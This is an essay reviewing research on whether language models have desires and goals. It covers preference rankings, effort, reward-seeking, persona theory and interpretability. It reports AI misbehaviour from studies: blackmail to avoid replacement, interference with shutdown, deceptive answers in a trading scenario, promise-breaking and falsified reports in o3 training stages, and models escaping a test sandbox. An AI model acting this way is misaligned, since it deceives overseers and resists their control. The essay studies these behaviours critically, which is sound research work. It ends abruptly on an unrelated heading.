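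The step from coherence to values is the weak part of this argument. Someone who ranks cities by population will also make transitive choices, without wanting any city to be large. Transitivity is evidence of a stable ranking, but a ranking can reflect knowledge, including knowledge of what a well-meaning assistant is supposed to say. The museum question avoids the A-or-B format, but it is still about a hypothetical fire.

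### One ranking or several

There is also some doubt about whether each model has a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model has a single ranking and noise is the same for every item, pandas in the invented example above have to beat cockroaches at least 84% of the time, because a larger gap can't produce a weaker preference. A figure of 75% would break this rule without making the preferences circular. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke the rule far more than sampling noise allows, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed.

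The utilities in Mazeika's study are a little more flexible than the kind this test rules out, because each outcome has its own variance. Unequal variances can produce some violations, but not circular preferences. Chawla and colleagues report a circular preference in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

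Their explanation comes from the theory of voting. A language model might rank pandas above cobras above cockroaches a third of the time, cobras above cockroaches above pandas another third, and cockroaches above pandas above cobras the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but across all three, the model prefers pandas to cobras, cobras to cockroaches, and cockroaches to pandas, each two times in three. A statistical model that first draws one of several rankings and then makes a noisy choice often predicted the language models' answers better than a single ranking did.

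Explaining human answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings, compared with about 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and only one for Gemma 4 31B. At least some of the extra rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing rather than competing values, because a small model, OLMo 3 7B, needed nearly five for comparisons of city populations, where only one order is correct. If the extra rankings do reflect values, a user who gets a single answer can't tell which set of values produced it. That would make it harder to say which desires the model has, for much the same reason that Goldstein and Levinstein worried about small changes in wording.

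### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People usually put more effort into getting things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do too, using seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. A post titled *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives a plainer account of the same study.

They first repeated the paired-choice procedure with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and some of the unpleasant rankings reappeared. For example, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

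Next, each model entered a writing competition. In the prompt, a sponsor offered to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, such as a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, and everything else stayed the same. The models wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models then compared the two entries without seeing the sponsor's offer. There were 8,400 such comparisons.

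A test like this needs tasks on which effort makes a difference. The researchers had first tried urging models on with standard science, mathematics and coding tests, and the scores didn't move, apparently because models already do their best on those. So they picked writing tasks where urging did help, and used three further comparisons to check that the set-up could detect a change in quality:

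| Version tested, and what it competed against | Wins for the version tested (95% interval) | Text features that moved the way judges liked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Urged to try harder, against no urging | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) | 88.1% (77.5 to 94.1) |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) | 66.1% (53.4 to 76.9) |
| Offered an outcome it prefers, against one it doesn't | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) | 52.5% (40.0 to 64.7) |
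| Offered a harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) | 40.7% (29.1 to 53.4) |

The win rates leave out ties, so 50% means the difference between the prompts had no effect. Urging produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes did not produce a reliable improvement in any of them.

As a check on the judges, the researchers tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and depth of argument. The last column shows how many shifted in the direction that the judges tended to reward. Nearly all of them did with urging, but only about half did when a preferred outcome was on offer, as expected by chance.

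Weak preferences don't seem to explain why the models didn't write better entries for the outcomes they preferred. If they did, the win rate should have risen with the gap in utility between outcomes, but the slope was 0.0040 (95% confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). The researchers also compared entries written for a preferred outcome with entries written for the same competition with no outcome mentioned. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing in this comparison. The slope against the outcome's utility was 0.0047 (interval −0.0060 to 0.0154). Both intervals include zero.

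The models could also have written better, since urging them produced entries that easily beat the plain version. Entries written for a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of the time against that same version. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

A small effect is still possible, since a true win rate of 53% would fit the data and more than half of the comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes ended in ties. One hint of an effect comes from the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this to the policy questions, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked but no better for policies they liked.

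The harmful outcomes, which included funding research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, deserve more attention than the study's headline gives them. Even after the researchers filtered out refusals, the entries written for these outcomes were worse than entries written with no outcome mentioned, so the outcome a sponsor offers clearly can change how well a model writes. Developers have presumably trained models not to help with bioweapons, and that aversion affected the writing, while the models' ranking of nationalities, which nobody trained them to have, did not.

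### Fake sponsors and missing humans

A model can probably tell that the sponsor is made up, and a person who suspected that wouldn't try harder for the pandas either. A reader raised this objection under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in exactly the same prompts and did change the writing. Also, when the models reasoned aloud, they rarely voiced suspicion and much more often treated the offer as real, according to two other language models that read the reasoning.

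Models' responses to harmful outcomes are weaker evidence that they believe the scenarios than they seem. Training against bioweapons may affect those responses even if the models don't believe the story, much as people flinch at a spider they know is rubber. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, though a model can recognize that a scenario is artificial without writing it down. The reader suggested looking inside the models for signs of disbelief, and the suggestion was welcomed in the reply.

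Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition. The study has no human comparison. The reply was that one would have been valuable but was beyond the project's scope and budget, and that the main point stands without it. However, the lack of a comparison seems to weaken that point. The study concludes that these preferences don't motivate models in the way that equivalent preferences might motivate humans, but nobody has checked whether a human translator would produce a better translation for pandas than for cobras. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for both, and would still have desires.

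The study is good evidence that paired-choice rankings poorly predict effort, at least in the seven models tested, which didn't include the most advanced ones because of cost. Its broader suggestion, that we should assume models lack desires until someone shows otherwise, depends partly on where one thinks the burden of proof lies. The rankings could also still matter, because a bias about nationality could do plenty of damage through a model's decisions even if it never affected the model's prose. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

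### Where preferences do show up in behaviour

Some preferences influence answers they should not affect. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, lowered its estimate to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and settled on 36 million. As the estimate fell, the summary of the model's reasoning repeatedly described it as honest.

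Most of the models in the study shifted their estimates to some degree. When asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models did not favour OpenAI in this way. In another test, a user asked for a random pick between two leisure activities, and several models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate conversation. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is the result that comes closest to contradicting Zhou and Ackerman.

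Preferences may have affected the estimates of giraffe spots but not the essays because the two experiments tested different kinds of preferences. Anthropic has published its views on how Claude should treat moral questions and Anthropic itself, and training may have made those attitudes more than a stated ranking. Another possible explanation is that the estimate directly settles the bet, while a slightly better essay only improves the odds of winning. Testing a model's nationality rankings in the giraffe bet would help distinguish these explanations.

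The giraffe result could also come from a model trying to please the user. A Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the good cause to get the money. If that is typical, the model misjudged what the user wanted, since the request was for an accurate number. Betley and colleagues infer values from behaviour in these tests, but they don't claim that models pursue the same values everywhere, and they describe many of the biases as small.

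*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer match between what models say and what they choose. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to coding tasks and low ratings to counting from one to a billion. When they rated the same task twice, the ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. The models tended to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model was offered a pair twice and picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other.

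A commenter offered this as a counterexample to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, but the two experiments measure different things. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task fixed and varied what success would bring, while Nahum and colleagues varied the task itself. The reply to the commenter points out that when a model says how much it would like to do a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will do it. Ratings correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41, but no motive is needed to explain why a model would give counting to a billion a low rating and then do it badly.

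The researchers also stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen, so the choice had no consequences for the model, and the model never had to stick with it. Some of the ratings also seem to repeat what humans write. The models rated themselves as highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people said a human would enjoy and an AI system wouldn't. A model that had learned which tasks sound appealing would produce both the ratings and the choices.

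Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably lowered both its reported motivation and the quality of its work. Encouragement and promises of money raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on quality. This is fairly consistent with the writing competition, where an incentive also changed what models said more readily than how well they performed.

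### Measuring pursuit of a goal that someone else set

Other researchers have left aside what models prefer and asked how hard they pursue a goal that a prompt gives them. Poor results alone can't answer this, because a model may fail for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what it could have achieved by using all of its abilities:

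goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it can measure only with a noisy ruler. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall its towers should be if it fully used this ability. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of its ability would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm (again with invented numbers), the model scores 2/3 because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random.

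Most models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher when told to "really go for it" and lower when told that its answer didn't matter. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and that order broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, so the score seems to capture a fairly general trait.

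The tested models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and current agents are far more persistent on long tasks. A more lasting limit is that the method only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early would get the same score whether it was pursuing the assigned goal weakly or pursuing a trained goal of brevity quite well.

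Looking inside the model may help with that. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B navigate small mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could decode a rough map of its position and the goal's, along with plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves broadly agreed with the decoded map and plans.

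The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. It more likely treated keys as worth having out of habit than because it wanted them, since keys matter in almost every maze and game that people have written about. Removing the door exposed this habit, which could be mistaken for a goal, because the model no longer had a reason to collect the key.

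Arghal and colleagues therefore have better evidence than a purely behavioural test would provide that the model represents a goal and acts in line with it. But the researchers chose the goal, so on Butlin's criteria this evidence bears more on agency than on desire.

### Do errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal?

If a model had a hidden goal, its mistakes might reveal it by consistently pointing in one direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that a powerful AI might also go wrong by not pursuing anything consistently. The familiar story of an AI that paves the Earth with paperclip factories assumes an extraordinarily consistent machine, but humans are clever and yet are often "a hot mess" of conflicting and changing objectives.

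Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement by giving models the same question at least 30 times. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has an error made up of bias. A model whose answers scatter has an error made up mostly of variance. In symbols,

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as consistent or less so on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected. The researchers conclude that advanced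 systems are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

RobertM soon objected, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a new model has an error of 0.10, of which 80% is variance. By the paper's definition, the new model is more incoherent, although its variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 and it is better in every respect that a user would notice.

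*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. The main result sorts questions by how much reasoning they took. Harder questions take more reasoning and also invite more scattered guesses, so the inconsistency may come from difficulty rather than length. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were still less consistent. However, a model may reason for longer on a given attempt because its reasoning has already become muddled.

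A more basic problem for the question of desire is that neither bias nor variance corresponds closely to having a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Variance could come from a model that wanted to deceive its users and used a different trick each time. If Chawla and colleagues are right that models switch between several consistent rankings, the switching would also look like incoherence, even if every answer followed from a definite set of preferences.

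Most of the measured failures look like ordinary unreliability, which is still useful evidence against the view that every failure of a current model reveals part of a single hidden plan. But a model has very little to gain by answering a chemistry exam question wrongly, so a model with a goal of its own would have had no reason to reveal it there.

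## Experiments on where an AI agent's goals come from

Researchers have also built scenarios in which a goal of the model's own would be more likely to show. In some, an agent learns that its company plans to replace it, or that an honest report would cost it money. Agents have often behaved badly in these scenarios, but the goal behind this behavior could have come from the researcher who wrote the scenario, the prompt that gave the agent its job, or the company that trained the model.

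Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, treats the origin of an agent's goals as an identification problem. Training and the current input determine a model's response, apart from the random draw of tokens, which can't supply a goal. So whenever an agent seems to pursue a goal, its behaviour is equally consistent with the goal coming entirely from outside and with the goal being the model's own. Shkolnikov counts behaviour as agency only if the system's own objective drives it, and knows of no experiment on deception that has shown this for a language model.

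If everything that training puts into a model counts as external, a trained model has nothing left that could be its own, so it's hard to see how any experiment could show that it has goals of its own. Shkolnikov contrasts models with bacteria and Venus flytraps, whose surroundings don't fully specify their inner states, but natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar much as training gave the model its habits. It seems more useful to ask where the goal is now. A goal in the weights, unlike one in the prompt, stays with the weights when they are moved or copied, and that matters for safety whoever put it there.

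### What a separating experiment would need

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online. The agent reads an email saying that a newer system will soon replace it, and falsely tells the staff that the newer system failed its tests. The agent may have lied to protect the site, because it expects the newer system to do worse. It may be imitating the threatened AIs that are common in fiction. The program that runs the model may keep sending it back to work whenever it tries to stop. Or training may have given it a tendency to stay in operation, whatever its task.

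To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. If they make it clear that the successor will run the site better, an agent that is only protecting the site should hand it over. They can also remove the fictional details, give the agent an unrelated task, or run the model without the program that keeps restarting it. If the agent still resists in all these versions, by whatever means each one allows, the tendency is probably in the weights. To find what in training caused it, researchers would need to train a second model without the suspected cause, such as stories about AI systems that resist shutdown or rewards for finishing tasks by any means. Persistence alone doesn't show that a model has a goal because, as Shkolnikov points out, a model with no objective also keeps producing text until it generates a token that ends its turn.

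Shkolnikov ran part of such an experiment on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager called Amy then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. A single lie could come from an unlucky random draw, so Shkolnikov didn't count lies. The measure was the probability that the model gave to the deceptive answer D, compared with the truthful answer T:

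q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

When the answer made no difference to Alpha's profits, q was still higher if Amy didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The chance to mislead somebody therefore affected the answer, but the effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence of where the deception came from. In some runs, the prompt gave Alpha an objective (preserve the gains) and a reason to lie (an honest report would forfeit them). In others, it also supplied the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised q by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. So both models got much of their deceptive strategy from the prompt and did not reliably work it out from the objective. Both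 are fairly small, and stronger models may need less help.

Asking a model afterwards what it was trying to do is much easier than running an experiment, but the model may make up its answer. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, so there had been no particular choice to report. When the prompt had named the secret option, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A model that says it lied to save itself may likewise be making up a plausible reason on the spot.

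Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns raised q for Gemma by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and still raised it by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. A trader who cared about returns would have become more honest in the second case. The result is exploratory, because the models did not reliably register the rule about payoffs. If it holds up, one explanation is that the instruction worked more by suggesting what sort of character Alpha was than by giving the model an objective.

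### The character and the model behind it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the helpful assistant that people meet in a chatbot as a character. To predict what people will write, a language model has to represent what they believe and want, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Posttraining then selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant. On this view, when a chatbot seems to want something, the desire belongs to the Assistant and not to the model that simulates it.

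Marks and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. The first is how training generalises. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nobody had rewarded them for this. It makes sense if training changes the model's idea of who the Assistant is, since someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because the Assistant was then only doing as asked.

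The second kind of evidence is human-like or story-like behaviour that posttraining had no obvious reason to produce. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". The model almost certainly took this goal from writing about AI takeover, where paperclips are the best-known example of a bad AI goal. If it had named a less famous goal, readers could easily have mistaken the transcript for an admission of a real one.

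The third kind of evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active after the model had learned to misbehave broadly, and turning this feature up or down changed how much the model misbehaved. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found an internal direction that tracks how much a model is behaving like an AI assistant. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, assistant-like people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may detect features inherited from the base model more easily than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

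These experiments leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the system. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is at one extreme and holds that the model has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Between these, posttraining might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play somebody who lies about it, or it could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still mislead users, and studying the Assistant's personality wouldn't reveal why.

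In one test of where an agent's goals come from, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and let the result decide whether to request a dice calculation or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the base model gave the two sides roughly equal chances.

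So the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant wasn't writing. The model itself may have those preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. But the Assistant's traits may also carry over to other characters the model writes, or the model may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. Without the usual chat formatting, posttrained models mostly continue text as base models do, with no sign of a separate agenda. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and completed the file.

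Marks and colleagues think this could change as posttraining grows. Through reinforcement learning, networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any examples of human play. Any goal-directedness they have can't come from a character in human writing. Reinforcement learning is now also a large part of how companies train language models.

### Pleasing the grader

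In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both lead to the same observable behaviour.

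Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, according to which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, and never how AI systems responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often a style f appeared:

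Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

R is the fraction of valid answers that use the style, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers set the grader against another party because a model's beliefs about what one party wants can affect its beliefs about what others want. In an early trial, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which party each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

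The main experiment used four successive stages of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later stages more strongly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, so training hadn't just made the model more responsive to whatever it read.

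Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test, this time on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
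| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late model looks honest in the last column, and a developer who saw only that result might have trusted it.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a goal-like tendency can be in a model's weights without anyone having asked for it. The prompts did not mention the grader's preferences, and the model broke its promise most often in the condition where it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. By Shkolnikov's strict standard, the tendency would still be external because training produced it. The experiment also can't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The tested stages are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

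Reward-seeking also differs from the older problem of reward-hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this scored points. The program was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model may also seek reward without hacking, for example by declining to cheat on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice. The two seem to be related, because training that rewarded hacks increased gpt-oss-120b's average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

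The result doesn't hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the researcher vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce it, or perhaps o3's training was unusual in some way.

Recent work on how traits spread during training gives some reason to suspect that narrowness matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become more common. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage Ā over other attempts at the same task, each batch of training adds to its log-weight by

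Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts gets ten times the push of an equally successful one that appears in 2%. A rare strategy therefore starts slowly even if it works well. The report's developers predicted changes more accurately from prevalence and advantage together than from prevalence alone, and found that reinforcement learning could change a behaviour's prevalence dramatically. That is some evidence against the idea that later training only brings out what is already common in a model.

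Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring these pressures. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If 1,000 training batches are divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced in 100 batches. With 100 environments, it is reinforced in only ten. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 batches either way. In the essay's toy mathematical model, reward-seeking could start out rarer than such tricks and still dominate if training was diverse enough.

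If this is right, training on a wider range of situations, the usual way to correct unwanted behaviour, could strengthen reward-seeking. It would still remove many narrow tricks, though, and a well-designed grader would still reward good behaviour when it was evaluating the model.

Distinguishing assigned goals from trained ones also helps explain accidents. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov attributes the objective to the task prompt and the persistence partly to the program that kept calling the models. Meinke blames reward-seeking, since training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face. Both could be partly right if the prompt set the objective and training made the models willing to go that far to achieve it. A fairly direct test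 would be to change what the models believe about the scoring while keeping the task the same. If Meinke is right, their behaviour should change.

### Agents that face replacement or shutdown

The best-known scenario tests concern an agent's own survival. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. Each agent had a business goal and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

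Anthropic also varied the possible causes of the blackmail. The blackmail almost disappeared when the agent faced no threat of replacement and its goal did not conflict with the company's plans. But some models still blackmailed when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. In the website example, we would expect this from an agent that was not simply protecting the site.

The blackmail doesn't show that the models wanted to survive. The emails contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and almost anyone asked to continue such a story would think of blackmail. Under the persona selection model, the scenario may bring out a character who fights back, even if the same Assistant would accept replacement in a less dramatic setting. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being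 tested. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting in an obvious test, but it is also consistent with a model that behaves better when it expects to be graded.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used a much simpler scenario in 2025. Models worked through basic maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

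Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The prompt told the models to finish their problems and to allow a shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority when they couldn't do both. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a statement that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unfinished. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then stopped resisting. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably have kept resisting, so ambiguity explains these models' behaviour in this scenario better than self-preservation does.

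Palisade then ran a larger test with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer and stronger instructions reduced interference considerably, but some models still interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity can't explain every case. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

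The remaining resistance could still come from a trained habit of finishing tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that a late stage of o3 would break a promise in order to complete its work if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and a model like that might well treat a shutdown as another obstacle. In most of these trials, the shutdown interfered with the assigned task, so a habit of finishing and a wish to survive would lead to much the same behaviour. A better test would let the model finish every problem before the shutdown. If it still resisted, that would be harder to explain as an effort to complete the task.

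An agent might block a shutdown because training gave it too strong a habit of finishing tasks, such as maths problems, or because it values its own survival. These explanations call for different remedies. Better instructions and rewards for stopping might correct the habit, but a model that valued its own survival could learn to comply only when it expected supervision. The difference may still matter less to the people who have to turn the system off than to philosophers, since the shutdown is blocked in either case.

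### Looking for a desire inside the network

When behaviour fits several explanations, researchers can try to find the goal inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have complete access to a model's internals, unlike a person's. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a model has desires.

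They object to a common procedure, listing the features of a mental state and then looking for something in the network that matches the list, because different states can match the same list. For example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. An internal detector might respond in the same way to acceptance and belief, since both guide what she says in court. To tell them apart, researchers have to see what she does when the stakes change, such as when the client asks to borrow her car.

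The same goes for desire. On one account that Friedman and Duede discuss, something that desires an outcome tends to act to bring it about, notice information that bears on it and attend to reasons for it. An internal state that correlates with the outcome could be a desire, a prediction, a fear or a memory of the instructions. Only the model's choices in varied circumstances show which role the state plays. In the maze experiment described earlier, researchers could decode the model's plans but discovered its habit of collecting keys only by removing the door.

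Findings about a model's internals can also support opposite conclusions. When a model had chosen "hat" to end a rhyming line, the alternative "cat" still affected how it wrote the rest of the line. The philosopher Williams took this as evidence that the model wasn't committed to its choice the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people who make plans also keep a backup plan in mind and leave room for it.

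They still see a role for interpretability, but they want researchers to start with behaviour across many settings, varying the prompt, tools, conversation history and training, and then look for mechanisms that explain it. They compare this to biology, where nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather.

But behaviour can also mislead, because a competent reward-seeker does exactly what its developers want whenever it expects a grader. Internal evidence can help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

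That comes close to List's condition for control, which is that changing a goal-like state should change what the system does. It also fits Friedman and Duede's argument, because the evidence that the representation mattered came from the change in behaviour. A similar experiment would help with the shutdown tests. Researchers would have to find a state that represents staying in operation, suppress it, and see whether the agent then allows the shutdown while working just as hard on its maths problems.

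## The theory of self-replication, from von Neumann to self-replicating spacecraft

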